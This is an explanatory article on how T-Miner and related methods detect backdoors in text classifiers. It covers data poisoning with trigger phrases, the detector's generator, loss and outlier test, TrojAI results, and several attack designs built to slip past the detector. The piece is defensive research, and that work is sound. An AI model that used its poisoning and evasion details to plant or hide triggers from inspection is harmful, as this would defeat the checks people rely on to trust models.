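# Detecting backdoored models with trained sequence-to-sequence detectors, and how a change of architecture defeats them

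## What it means to detect a backdoor in a finished model

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has put into a machine-learning model. It appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger, and the model works normally on all other inputs. The trigger may be a word, a phrase or a style of writing in a text classifier, and is often a small patch of pixels in an image classifier. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the attack to 2017, when Gu and colleagues showed that an image classifier could learn to misread any picture with such a patch on it. Many researchers call backdoors "trojans", a word that also appears in the names of tools and research programmes.

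Model-level detection means deciding whether a whole trained model has a backdoor, without knowing the trigger. T-Miner does this for text classifiers by training a text generator against the suspect model. The *T-Miner* paper (Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues, 2021) reported 98.75% accuracy in telling clean models from backdoored ones. In *PICCOLO*, Liu, Shen and colleagues later ran T-Miner on models built largely around BERT and GPT, two much bigger language networks, and it did little better than guessing.

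### How poisoned examples create a backdoor

Attackers usually insert a backdoor by tampering with the training data. The attacker picks a trigger phrase and a target class, inserts the phrase somewhere in each of a fraction of the training examples, and changes those examples' labels to the target class. A model trained on the mixture, whether by the attacker or by an unsuspecting developer, learns its ordinary task from the untouched examples and learns from the altered ones to predict the target class when the trigger phrase appears.

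Azizi and colleagues illustrate the result with a classifier of film reviews. The classifier marks a review containing the phrase "a film so graceless and devoid of merit" as negative with 91% confidence. Inserting the word "screenplay" before "merit" changes the classification to positive, with 95% confidence. A human reader would find the new sentence clumsy but still read the review as negative.

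Ordinary testing gives almost no hint of a backdoor. When Azizi and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data for their film-review classifiers, the backdoored models scored 83.39% on clean reviews, against 84.05% for models without a backdoor. Their attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that a backdoored model assigns to the attacker's chosen class, was 97.82%.

Trying every possible trigger is impractical except for the shortest ones. Azizi and colleagues used phrases of one to four words, and their smallest vocabulary, for restaurant reviews, had about 9,000 words. That allows 9,000⁴, or roughly 6.6 × 10¹⁵, four-word sequences. Some triggers are not fixed phrases, and Liu and colleagues describe two attacks of this kind. In Hidden Killer, the trigger is a sentence structure, such as an opening clause with "when you". In Combination Lock, a secret model swaps words for near-synonyms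 ("almost" becomes "practically"), and the pattern of substitutions activates the backdoor. A trigger can also work only under certain conditions, such as in the first half of a text or on reviews of one class.

### Checking the model, its data or its inputs

Defenders can look for signs of a backdoor in the training data, in the inputs sent to a model in use, or in the model itself. Cleaning the training data by finding and removing altered examples requires access to that data. Input-level detection runs while the model is in use, and *TED++* (2025) compares it to a firewall that blocks poisoned inputs. It can protect a service, but it can't determine whether a model has a backdoor until someone sends a triggered input, and an attacker may wait a long time to do that.

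Model-level detection takes place before anyone relies on the model. It suits someone who has downloaded a network from a public repository or paid another company to train one, and who never saw the training data. It is also useful because modern training sets are so large, public and crowdsourced that securing them is impractical, according to the intelligence research agency IARPA's programme page *TrojAI*. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defence and found that nearly 60% of the methods work after training, including both detection and removal.

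A clean model can also have words that flip its verdicts, because it learned a crude shortcut from untampered data. Azizi and colleagues found such phrases in clean text classifiers, where they work on nearly any input and look much like planted triggers. So finding a phrase that flips the verdict isn't enough to identify a backdoor; there must also be some reason to think that somebody planted it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes false alarms as a major problem throughout IARPA's programme, often because a detector had picked up ordinary classification errors.

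### What the defender has to work with

Detection methods differ in the access and data they require, and comparisons that ignore this can mislead. With full access, the defender has the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), can feed in any text and can observe every internal layer. With outputs-only access, the defender can send in text and see only the predictions, as a customer of an online service would. With either kind of access, the defender may also have clean samples, which are ordinary labelled inputs known to contain no trigger. Abad and colleagues call having such a set a standard assumption in the literature.

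T-Miner needs full access to the model but no clean samples. PICCOLO, the detector that Liu and colleagues built, needs the model and up to 20 clean sentences per class. Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), which *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) introduced, needs only the model's outputs, but its user must first train many other models on the same task. Khilar's method for language models, described in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), examines the weights without running the model or using any data. It recovered a piece of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two fairly small models, but in 0 of 16 when an attacker arranged the weights to evade the scan.

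### Generators, searches and population-trained classifiers

Liu and colleagues sort detectors for text models into three families. T-Miner belongs to the family that trains a generator, in its case a sequence-to-sequence network, which reads one text and writes another. The generator is trained to rewrite text so that the suspect model changes its answer, while keeping most of the wording. If the model has a backdoor, the words the generator adds should tend to include the trigger.

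Trigger inversion tries to recover the trigger itself by optimisation. The defender starts with a blank insertion in some clean sentences and adjusts it step by step, following the gradient (the direction of change that most raises the score of the wrong class). This works well for images, where a pixel can be made slightly brighter, but words can't be changed by such small amounts. The search therefore tends to run over the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network, and it can end at a point that corresponds to no word. In one backdoored model that Liu and colleagues examined, the search found a point that changed the model's classification of all 20 test sentences. The actual trigger was "immensity", but the real word nearest to that point was "lankan", which had an attack success rate of only 0.25.

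The remaining family of methods, which we can call population-trained detectors, treats each model as one example in a classification problem. The defender collects many models, labels each one clean or backdoored, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. MNTD represents each model by its outputs on a set of specially tuned inputs. Other detectors in this family use the weights. Reese and colleagues describe one that computes simple statistics for each layer, such as the minimum, the mean and various norms, and passes them to a standard algorithm like a random forest.

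T-Miner and MNTD are both "trained detectors", but they are trained very differently. T-Miner trains a new generator for each suspect model, using strings of random words that the suspect model itself labels. The generator's training includes no examples of models labelled clean or backdoored. A population-trained detector such as MNTD learns from such labelled models before it is applied to the suspect. A change of architecture can hurt T-Miner because the generator may be poorly matched to the suspect model, and it can hurt a population-trained detector because the suspect may be unlike any model in the training collection.

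### Recurrent networks, transformers and tokens

An architecture is the design of a network, including its size and the way it splits text into units, or tokens. Recurrent networks read a text one token at a time and update a summary of it at each step. The simplest ones tend to lose early words by the end of a long text. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the somewhat simpler gated recurrent unit (GRU) address this with learned gates that control how much of the old summary survives each step. T-Miner's generator uses GRU layers, and in four of the five classification tasks on which Azizi and colleagues tested it, the suspect models were types of LSTM.

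Transformers process the tokens of a text together. A mechanism called attention combines each token's representation with those of other tokens, weighted by relevance, so that the result reflects the token and its context. Transformers vary widely in size, from BERT to the much smaller network with two attention heads (parallel attention units) that Azizi and colleagues used for their fifth task.

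Pretraining is a first round of training on a large body of text, before anyone has a particular task in mind. Google did this for BERT and OpenAI for the GPT series. Other developers then add a small classifier on top of the pretrained network and train on their own labelled examples, sometimes adjusting the pretrained network as well. A suspect model built this way contains a lot that has nothing to do with film reviews.

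The classifiers in T-Miner's original tests had vocabularies of whole words. Pretrained transformers mostly use subword tokens, which are pieces of words that can be combined to form words missing from the vocabulary. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the tokeniser splits "judgements" into "judgement" and "s". A one-word trigger may therefore become several tokens. BERT has about 30,000 tokens, and its standard version represents each as an embedding, a list of 768 numbers.

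### TrojAI

Much of the evidence on all these methods comes from TrojAI, a research programme that IARPA announced in 2019 and began in 2020. Research teams built detectors, while NIST and other partners, including the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, built the models and ran the tests. Each round had a new collection of clean and backdoored models for one kind of task. NIST published a labelled training set for developing detectors and kept a test set sealed on its own machines. Teams submitted software, which NIST ran on one model at a time, on a computer without a network connection, before posting the score on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit again about every twelve hours, which let them tune a detector to the test score, so NIST held back another sealed set to check for this. Round 5, which NIST's *nlp-sentiment-classification-mar2021* documents, had 1,656 training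 models and 504 test models. Each model had an LSTM or GRU classifier on top of a pretrained BERT, GPT-2 or DistilBERT (a smaller relative of BERT). The pretrained part never changed, so the backdoor had to be in the recurrent part. Some of that round's official labels were wrong because a packaging error put triggers into supposedly clean models, and NIST now recommends using the similar round 6 instead. Over the whole programme, the testers produced 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored.

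### Measuring a detector

Suppose a test has 50 clean models and 50 backdoored ones. A false positive is a clean model that the detector labels backdoored, and a false negative is a backdoored model that it labels clean. Accuracy is the share of all 100 labels that are correct. If a detector catches 45 of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 of the clean ones, it has 5 false negatives, 10 false positives and an accuracy of 85%. A detector that labels every model clean is right about the 50 clean ones, so its accuracy is 50%.

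Many detectors give each model a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a model counts as backdoored. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, measures how well the scores separate backdoored models from clean ones without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. In this example there are 50 × 50 = 2,500 such pairs. A perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1.0, and random guessing gives about 0.5.

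| Detector | False negatives | False positives | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every model clean | 50 | 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Calls every model backdoored | 0 | 50 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Gives yes-or-no verdicts, 85 of them right (as above) | 5 | 10 | 85% | 0.85 |
| Ranks every model correctly, with the threshold far too low | 0 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |

Accuracy and AUC are equal when a detector gives only yes-or-no answers and the test has equal numbers of clean and backdoored models. When a detector gives scores, the two can differ greatly, as in the last row of the table. TrojAI had a related problem with its first main measure, cross-entropy, which penalised confident mistakes so heavily that teams spent much of their time adjusting their detectors' confidence levels. The programme eventually switched to AUC.

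Accuracy also depends on the mix of models. If 99 models in 100 are clean, a detector that calls every model clean has 99% accuracy but an AUC of 0.5. False positives matter more, too, when backdoored models are rare. If the 85% detector had the same error rates on a repository of 1,000 models, 10 of them backdoored, it would catch 9 of the 10 but also flag 198 clean models.

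## How a sequence-to-sequence detector works

To use T-Miner, the defender picks a source class, such as negative reviews, and a target class, such as positive ones. The generator learns to rewrite source-class texts so that the suspect model assigns them to the target class. Azizi and colleagues call the new words in a rewrite a perturbation. T-Miner then checks whether any perturbation works on most texts, and whether the suspect model's internal representation of it is unusual. Since the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, any ordered pair of classes could be the right one. A model with two classes has two such pairs, and a news classifier with four has 12.

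Hu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*, designed the kind of generator that T-Miner uses. They wanted to change one property of a sentence, such as its sentiment or tense, and keep everything else the same. Switching only the sentiment setting produced the pair "the film is strictly routine!" and "the film is full of imagination." A second network classified the sentiment of each generated sentence, and training adjusted the generator until the classification matched the setting. T-Miner replaces that second network with the suspect model, whose weights stay fixed.

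### Training on nonsense

T-Miner uses no clean samples, so it trains its generator on strings of 15 words drawn at random from the suspect model's vocabulary. One string in the paper begins "injection remainder severed wipe pessimism".

The generator consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the string through a layer of 700 GRU units and compresses it into a list of 700 numbers. The decoder, also with 700 GRU units, uses that list to write a new string one word at a time, assigning a probability to every word in the vocabulary at each step. A control variable sets the class that the new string should have.

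The generator is first trained to reproduce 100,000 random strings, a stage that uses only the vocabulary of the suspect model. Azizi and colleagues then connect the generator to the suspect model and train it on 5,000 random strings that the suspect model has labelled. A classifier with two classes assigns one of them to any input, even a random string, and T-Miner needs only that label. The generator trains in both directions, from source to target and back, to help it learn the patterns in each class.

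These strings contain very little direct information about a trigger. If every word is equally likely, 5,000 strings of 15 words contain each word in the restaurant-review vocabulary about eight times, and any particular three-word phrase almost certainly never appears. The generator therefore has to find the trigger from how its rewrites change the suspect model's output, because it can't learn the trigger by copying examples.

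### The loss

Training adjusts the generator to reduce a single number, the loss:

total loss = 1.0 × reconstruction + 0.5 × classification + 0.03 × diversity

The reconstruction loss measures how far the rewrite departs from the input. It is a cross-entropy, which at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder gives to the original word. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. A generator trained on this term alone would copy its input.

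The classification loss applies the same formula to the suspect model's probability for the target class. If the target is "positive", a rewrite has a loss of 0.05 when the suspect model assigns "positive" a probability of 95%, and a loss of 3.00 when that probability is 5%.

These two terms conflict. Every changed word raises the reconstruction loss, so the generator does best by changing only a few words that have a large effect on the classification. A trigger is such a change, so training against a backdoored model should push the generator towards it.

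Azizi and colleagues credit the weights 1.0 and 0.5 to Hu's team, although that team's paper gives 0.1 for the classification term. Azizi's team found the diversity weight of 0.03 by grid search (trying a range of values) and used the same three weights for all five tasks.

### Getting gradients through words

Training the generator requires a gradient, which measures how much the classification loss would change if each of the generator's weights changed slightly. Choosing actual words breaks this calculation. Suppose "stuffed" is already the decoder's top choice, and its probability rises from 0.50 to 0.51. The output string stays the same, and so does the suspect model's classification. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the loss can jump suddenly where one word overtakes another.

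The solution of Hu and colleagues, which T-Miner adopts, is not to choose a word during training. The decoder passes on its whole list of probabilities, and the classifier uses them to average its word embeddings into a "soft" word. Take an invented vocabulary of three words with embeddings of two numbers each: "stuffed" is (1, 0), "table" is (0, 1) and "slow" is (−1, 0). If the decoder gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the soft word is

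0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1) + 0.1 × (−1, 0) = (0.6, 0.2)

Any small change in the probabilities moves this point slightly, which changes the suspect model's output. The gradient can therefore pass from that output back through the suspect model's layers and embeddings to the generator.

The drawback is that the suspect model is classifying inputs that nobody could type, since (0.6, 0.2) isn't any of the three words. Hu and colleagues narrow the gap by gradually lowering a setting called the temperature, which sharpens the probabilities until nearly all the weight is on one word, but some mismatch remains. *Content preserving text generation with attribute controls* (2018) warns that generators trained on soft words behave differently once they have to choose real ones, and that the approximation gets worse as the vocabulary grows. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) argues that the discrete nature of text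 prevents gradient descent from training a trigger generator at all, and uses a large language model to propose triggers instead. That seems too strong as a general claim, because T-Miner does train its generator with gradient descent.

### Pushing a batch towards one change

With only the first two losses, the generator would probably find a different change for each string, whereas an attacker's trigger is a single change that works on nearly all of them. Azizi and colleagues therefore added the diversity loss, which penalises variety in the perturbations within each training batch.

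T-Miner subtracts each input from its rewrite. With ordinary words, an added word leaves a 1 and a removed word leaves a −1. T-Miner then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1, which discards the removals, normalises the remaining values into shares, and computes their Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log p. The entropy is zero if one addition has the whole share and highest if many additions have equal shares.

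Suppose a batch has four strings, the generator replaces one word in each, and we pool the four added words into one distribution.

| Words added to the four strings | Shares | Entropy | Entropy × 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful, perfect, fresh, stuffed | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 1.39 | 0.042 |
| stuffed, stuffed, stuffed, wonderful | ¾, ¼ | 0.56 | 0.017 |
| stuffed, stuffed, stuffed, stuffed | 1 | 0 | 0 |

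All three batches change one word per string, so we can treat their reconstruction losses as equal. If their rewrites are also equally good at changing the classification, the last batch has the lowest total loss. This can hold even if its word is slightly less effective. Suppose the suspect model gives the target class 95% confidence with the four different words and only 88% with "stuffed". The weighted classification loss is then about 0.038 higher for "stuffed", but the diversity loss is 0.042 lower, so the total is still lower. At 80% confidence, the total would be higher. Real batches are larger, and soft words spread their probability over the whole vocabulary, so the actual figures differ, but the diversity loss still favors repeating one word.

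The paper's pseudocode omits the minus sign from the entropy formula. Minimising the formula as written would increase variety, but the text makes clear that training should reduce it.

The diversity term carries no information about backdoors. Four copies of "wonderful" also have zero entropy, and if "wonderful" changes the suspect model's classification as reliably as the trigger does, the loss does not favour the trigger. The term still seems to help in practice, since T-Miner missed 16 of 50 backdoored models without it.

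### From rewrites to candidate phrases

After training the generator, T-Miner feeds it 1,000 random strings that the suspect model assigns to the source class. The decoder must now output real words. In greedy search, it takes the most probable word at each step. The perturbation consists of the output words that weren't in the input, in the order they appear.

In one of the paper's examples, the input contains "expansion bernard destined whisky may" and the output contains "expansion nail destined suspense may". The rest of the 15-word string is unchanged, so the candidate trigger is "nail suspense". Azizi and colleagues had planted "nail biting suspense" as one of the triggers in their models. After removing duplicates, they had about 10 to 250 candidates for each restaurant-review model, clean or backdoored.

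Greedy search can miss a trigger word that is only slightly less probable than the top choice, and because each word influences those after it, one bad choice can spoil the rest of the string. T-Miner therefore also makes variants of each candidate. For each word in the candidate, it looks up the K most probable words at the step where the decoder chose that word, and substitutes them one at a time while keeping the other words. With K = 2, a two-word candidate gives four variants. Azizi and colleagues used K = 5, so a three-word candidate gives up to 15.

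Many candidates work only on the string that produced them. To remove these, T-Miner inserts each candidate as a single phrase, at a random position, into 200 random strings from the source class. It keeps the candidate if the suspect model then assigns at least 60% of these strings to the target class.

Candidates might cause misclassification more easily in nonsense strings than in real sentences, so Azizi and colleagues compared the two. Candidates with a misclassification rate of 60% on nonsense had rates on real text of 52% for news, 63% for restaurant reviews, 71% for hate speech, 93% for film reviews and 97% for fake news. The nonsense test is a usable but rough substitute for real text in these five tasks.

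### Clean models have trigger-like words too

Phrases that flip a clean model's classifications can also pass this filter. Researchers call such a phrase a universal adversarial perturbation, meaning a single change that makes a model misclassify most inputs even though nobody planted it. *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification* (2019) traces the idea to 2017 work on images by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

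Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, showed that such phrases are easy to find in text models. Their search starts with a phrase such as "the the the" and repeatedly uses gradients to replace its words with ones that raise the wrong class's score across a batch of texts. For a clean LSTM trained on film reviews, they barred words with obvious sentiment and still found "zoning tapping fiennes". Putting that phrase in front of positive reviews cut the model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, so at least 66% of the reviews it had classified correctly flipped.

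The same researchers found that one word can be enough to change the output of models that decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Putting "nobody" at the start of the second sentence made one model label 99.43% of the "follows" cases as contradictions. The word worked just as well on a model they hadn't used to find it, whose accuracy on those cases dropped from 90.88% to 0.50%. Wallace and colleagues link such words to biases in the training data, which would explain why the same word works on different models.

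T-Miner allows sentiment words, so a closer comparison is the search that Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran on film reviews in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, which also allowed them. The phrase "vividly thought-provoking captivating" cut a clean model's accuracy on negative reviews from 89% to 9%. Even "good, funny, comedy", which they got by counting frequent words in positive reviews, cut it to 44%.

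Clean transformers have the same weakness. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) tried every word in BERT's vocabulary on clean classifiers, which took 197 hours of computing for news and 115 for film reviews. The most powerful 0.1% of words, about 30, could change the classification of as many as 38.7% of news items and 49.4% of film reviews. These rates are slightly inflated compared with T-Miner's because Xu and colleagues counted a success if the word worked in any position, whereas T-Miner tries a random position. But they changed only one word, and T-Miner's candidates often have two or three.

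### Looking for an outlier in the hidden layer

Azizi and colleagues use the suspect model's last hidden layer, which the network computes just before it assigns a class, to separate triggers from words that strongly affect the classification for ordinary reasons. They hypothesize that a phrase containing trigger words produces values in this layer far from those of other phrases in the same class, while ordinary positive words, however strong, should produce values close to the rest. They took the idea from earlier work on finding poisoned training examples, and they support it with observations on their own models rather than a theoretical argument.

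For comparison, T-Miner generates 1,000 phrases of random words, with the same mix of lengths as the surviving candidates, and keeps only those that the suspect model assigns to the target class. It runs these and the candidates through the suspect model and records the hidden values for each phrase. Each phrase produced 6,400 values in the restaurant-review models, which matches 128 LSTM units at each of 50 word positions, and 184,320 in the news models.

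Principal component analysis (PCA) shortens the lists. It finds the directions in which the phrases differ most and describes each phrase by its position along those directions. T-Miner keeps enough directions to account for 95% of the variation, which meant two to five for restaurant and film reviews and between 181 and 480 for the news models.

A clustering method called DBSCAN then looks for phrases that lie apart from the others. It has two settings, a distance and a minimum number of neighbours. A point with enough neighbours within that distance forms a cluster with them, and any point outside every cluster is an outlier. T-Miner sets the minimum to the logarithm of the number of phrases, which is about seven for 1,000 phrases if the logarithm is natural. It classifies the suspect model as backdoored if DBSCAN finds any outlier, and as clean otherwise.

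The rule is fixed, but the distance varies from model to model. The usual way to choose it is to plot each point's distance to one of its near neighbours, in sorted order, and look for where the curve turns steep. The instructions that Azizi and colleagues published with their code include a step for reading this value off a plot by eye when testing a backdoored model, but not when testing a clean one. That works in an experiment where the user already knows which models have backdoors, but someone testing an unknown model would have to use one procedure for both.

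In the developers' models, the random phrases formed one large cluster. Universal perturbations usually joined it or, if there were many of them, formed their own cluster. At least one phrase with a trigger word lay far from both. But in three clean restaurant-review models, phrases such as "delicious wonderful perfect" were also outliers, so T-Miner wrongly flagged the models. The word "delicious" appeared in 20% of the positive reviews in the training data, and the classifiers had learned an unusually strong link between it and the positive class. Azizi and colleagues call such phrases inherent triggers. The outlier test responds to the strength and form of an association inside the model and can't determine whether someone planted it.

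### An example: "white stuffed meatballs"

One of the backdoored restaurant-review models had the trigger "white stuffed meatballs". T-Miner's generator recovered only the word "stuffed", which appeared in candidate phrases with unrelated words, such as "goto stuffed wonderful". When T-Miner inserted this phrase into 200 random strings from the negative class, the misclassification rate was 0.98, far above the threshold of 0.6. The phrase therefore went on to the last test. Its hidden values lay outside the clusters, so DBSCAN marked it as an outlier and T-Miner correctly declared the model backdoored.

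The phrase "goto stuffed wonderful" would be less useful to a defender who wanted the trigger itself, because blocking reviews that contain it would stop none of the attacker's inputs. It is also unclear how much of the 0.98 came from the backdoor, since "wonderful" would push a text towards the positive class in a clean model too. But T-Miner needs only a phrase with enough of the trigger in it to pass the filter and stand out in the hidden layer. Azizi and colleagues point out that Neural Cleanse, a trigger-inversion method for images, also works in some cases where it recovers only part of the trigger pattern.

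### What T-Miner needs from each suspect model

For each suspect model, T-Miner starts again from the pretrained generator, which has only learned to reproduce strings, and trains it further. Azizi and colleagues pretrained the generator in an average of 57 minutes on a single graphics card, and needed to do so only once for each vocabulary. The remaining steps took about 14 minutes per suspect model.

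The detector uses no labelled models, either to train the generator or to reach a verdict. Other models influence it only through its settings. For example, the grid search for the diversity weight must have been run on some suspect models.

What T-Miner does use is the inside of the suspect model, at nearly every step:

| Step | What it takes from the suspect model |
|---|---|
| Making random strings and pretraining the generator | Vocabulary |
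| Labelling the 5,000 training strings | Predicted classes |
| Training the generator against the suspect model | Vocabulary, word embeddings, and gradients through all the layers |
| Reading out candidates and their variants | Vocabulary |
| Filtering candidates at 60% | Predicted classes |
| Making random phrases for comparison | Vocabulary and predicted classes |
| Looking for outliers | Values in the last hidden layer |

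The generator's vocabulary must have the same entries as the suspect model's, in the same order, because a soft word is a list with one probability for each entry, and the suspect model uses those probabilities to weight its own embeddings. The vocabulary also limits what T-Miner can find, because T-Miner builds every candidate from these entries. With subword tokens, the generator may have to assemble a trigger word from its pieces.

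The gradients pass through the whole suspect model before they reach the generator, so they depend on its depth and layer types as well as its embeddings. The outlier test also depends on the architecture, because the size of the hidden layer and how phrases spread out within it determine how many directions PCA keeps and what distance DBSCAN should use. Azizi and colleagues chose DBSCAN because it was the most accurate and robust of the four outlier detectors they tried, but they compared them in their own setting, where most suspect models were LSTMs.

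## The developers' own tests: near-perfect accuracy, with one small transformer

In their main test of T-Miner, published in 2021, Azizi and colleagues ran it on 480 text classifiers, half of them backdoored, and it misclassified three. A 2020 Virginia Tech thesis, *Defending Against Trojan Attacks on Neural Network-based Language Models*, had reported 97% accuracy on 400 classifiers for restaurant reviews, film reviews and hate speech. The 2021 paper added two news classification tasks, and the only transformers in the study were trained for one of them.

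### The 480 classifiers

| Task | Texts | Vocabulary (words) | Architecture | Clean + backdoored models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews (Yelp) | 20,000 | 9,000 | Three LSTM layers | 40 + 40 |
| Film reviews | 16,800 | 18,800 | Three LSTM layers | 40 + 40 |
| Hate speech | 30,700 | 10,000 | One LSTM layer | 40 + 40 |
| News topics (AG News) | 127,000 | 20,000 | One bidirectional LSTM layer, which reads the text forwards and backwards | 80 + 80 |
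| Fake news (Fakeddit) | 922,000 | 19,000 | Transformer with two attention heads | 40 + 40 |

The news-topic task had twice as many models because Azizi and colleagues tried two attacks there, one that made models label world news as sport and another that made them label business news as science and technology. Each set of 40 backdoored models had 40 different triggers, ten each of one, two, three and four words. The fake-news triggers included "golden retriever" and "throwback graduation party nights". The clean models for a task differed only in their starting weights and the random split of the data.

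The backdoors were strong, with average attack success rates from 97.8% to 99.8%. The backdoored models' accuracy on clean text was less than 0.7 percentage points below that of the clean models. The paper's total of 1,100 models also includes several hundred built for other experiments, mostly on attacks designed to evade T-Miner.

### Three errors in 480

The team reported results for greedy search alone and for Top-K search, which adds the variants built from the five most probable words at each step.

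| Task | Greedy: false negatives | Greedy: false positives | Top-K: false negatives | Top-K: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 0 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Film reviews | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Hate speech | 6 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| News topics | 19 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Fake news | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
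| All tasks | 25 of 240 | 4 of 240 | 0 of 240 | 3 of 240 |

The paper reports an accuracy of 98.75%, which is slightly lower than the 99.4% these counts give (three errors in 480 models). The 98.75% is the share of clean models that T-Miner labelled clean (237 of 240). The paper's greedy figures are also too low. It gives 87.5% overall and 78.33% for news topics, but the counts give 94.0% and 88.1%.

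On this balanced test, 99.4% accuracy is the same as an AUC of 0.994. Liu and colleagues later measured an AUC of 0.53 on their BERT- and GPT-type models.

Greedy search missed 19 news models, all with the attack from world news to sport. The generator proposed sports words such as "nba", "nascar" and "stadium" instead of the trigger, and these didn't change enough classifications to pass the 60% filter. Greedy search also missed six hate-speech models, which had triggers of three or four words. Some candidates contained trigger words, usually just one, but they also failed the filter. Top-K search fixed these cases by recovering more of the trigger or by combining a trigger word with other influential words. Azizi and colleagues measured this improvement on the same 480 models and don't describe a separate held-out set like the one TrojAI used.

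T-Miner rarely recovered a whole trigger unless it was a single word. Out of 60 triggers of each length, it found all the one-word triggers, but only 16 with two words, 2 with three words and none with four. As with the "white stuffed meatballs" model, recovering part of the trigger was enough for a correct verdict.

At these error rates, T-Miner would be a useful screening tool. In a repository of 1,000 models, 10 of them backdoored, it would catch all 10 and wrongly flag about 12 clean models.

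### The diversity loss and the running time

Azizi and colleagues tried T-Miner without the diversity loss on 50 backdoored models, ten from each task, and it missed 16. In seven of those, the generator produced no trigger words. In the other nine it produced some, but the candidates containing them failed the filter. The experiment included no clean models, so it can't show how the diversity loss affects false positives. The paper also doesn't break down the misses by task, so it is unclear whether the transformers depended on the diversity loss more than the LSTMs did.

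Testing one model took from about 11 minutes for restaurant reviews to 18 minutes for fake news, after 49 to 65 minutes of pretraining. Most of the time per model went to training the generator against the suspect model.

These times appear to cover one pair of source and target classes. For news topics, the team knew which pair each attack used and reported results for that pair. A defender would have to check all 12 pairs, which could take up to three hours at about 15 minutes each. Each extra check could also produce a false alarm.

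### Attacks designed against T-Miner

An attacker who knows how T-Miner works can try to build a backdoor it will miss. Azizi and colleagues tested several such designs, some aimed at the generator and others at the filter or the outlier test. Top-K search caught all 130 models built with three of these designs. T-Miner also caught all 40 models in which the trigger worked on only one class of restaurant review, and it correctly passed 40 clean models built for comparison. It missed 16 of 150 models with deliberately weak backdoors, all 16 of them hate-speech classifiers, but a weak backdoor is less useful to the attacker.

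In the hardest case, the attacker chose triggers that blend in with ordinary text, and T-Miner missed 25 of 150 models. It flagged the other 125, but its generator recovered part of the actual trigger in only 62 of them. T-Miner flagged the remaining 63 because some other phrase was an outlier. The poisoned training may have made those phrases unusual too, but phrases of the same kind caused the three false positives in the main test, so an outlier without a trigger word is weak evidence of a backdoor.

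### The transformer was very small

The fake-news classifiers were the only transformers in the main test, and T-Miner labelled all 80 correctly with either search method. With Top-K search, it also caught all 80 backdoored fake-news models in the attack experiments. It thus detected all 120 backdoored transformers across the two sets of experiments, which is good evidence that attention alone doesn't defeat the method.

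But these networks had little in common with BERT beyond attention. According to the paper's appendix, each word had an embedding of 32 numbers. After the attention step, the network averaged the results for all the words and passed the average through a layer of 20 units to a single output. The appendix doesn't give the number of transformer blocks, each of which is a round of attention followed by a small conventional network. The listed sizes match those in *Text classification with Transformer* (Nandan, 2020), a one-block beginner's example for the Keras programming library.

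As coded, the network in Nandan's example has about 658,000 parameters, all but about 11,000 of them in the tables that represent words and their positions. If the fake-news classifiers also had one block, they were about this size. BERT's table of token embeddings alone has about 23 million parameters (30,000 tokens with 768 numbers each), and its many transformer layers add more.

The hidden layer was also small, so the outlier test had only 160 values for each phrase in the fake-news models. PCA needed between 79 and 132 directions, about 49% to 83% of those available, to cover 95% of the variation. In the restaurant-review models, a few directions out of thousands had been enough. The outlier test worked in both settings, which counts in its favour because the phrases were spread out very differently in each.

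The generator, however, recovered less of the trigger from the transformers. It found exactly one trigger word in each of the 40 backdoored models in the main test, including the 30 whose triggers had two to four words. In the other four tasks, it found at least two words in 55 of the 150 models with longer triggers. The difference is too large to be due to chance. The generator may get poorer guidance from a transformer, or something about the fake news task may explain the difference.

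Forty models are also too few to rule out a modest error rate. If T-Miner's true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in 40 backdoored models is (1 − p)⁴⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 7.2%, so a miss rate of up to about 7% is compatible with the result at the 95% confidence level. Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the general limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n) for n cases, in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, for small drug trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. They also repeat a warning from diagnostic testing that zero false negatives in a small sample can make people unreasonably optimistic.

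| Fake-news models with no errors | Number | Highest error rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, four-word triggers only | 10 | 26% |
| Backdoored, main test | 40 | 7.2% |
| Clean, main test | 40 | 7.2% |
| Backdoored, main test and attack experiments together | 120 | 2.5% |

The last row pools several kinds of attack, so it is only a rough guide. All four limits apply only if the next model is the same small network as those in the test, trained on the same data in much the same way, so they don't limit the error rate for a different transformer.

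### Each task had only one architecture

For each task, Azizi and colleagues experimented to find an accurate design, then used it for both the clean and the backdoored models. This allows a fair comparison between clean and backdoored models, but the tests cannot isolate the effect of architecture, because only the fake-news task had transformers and it had no LSTMs.

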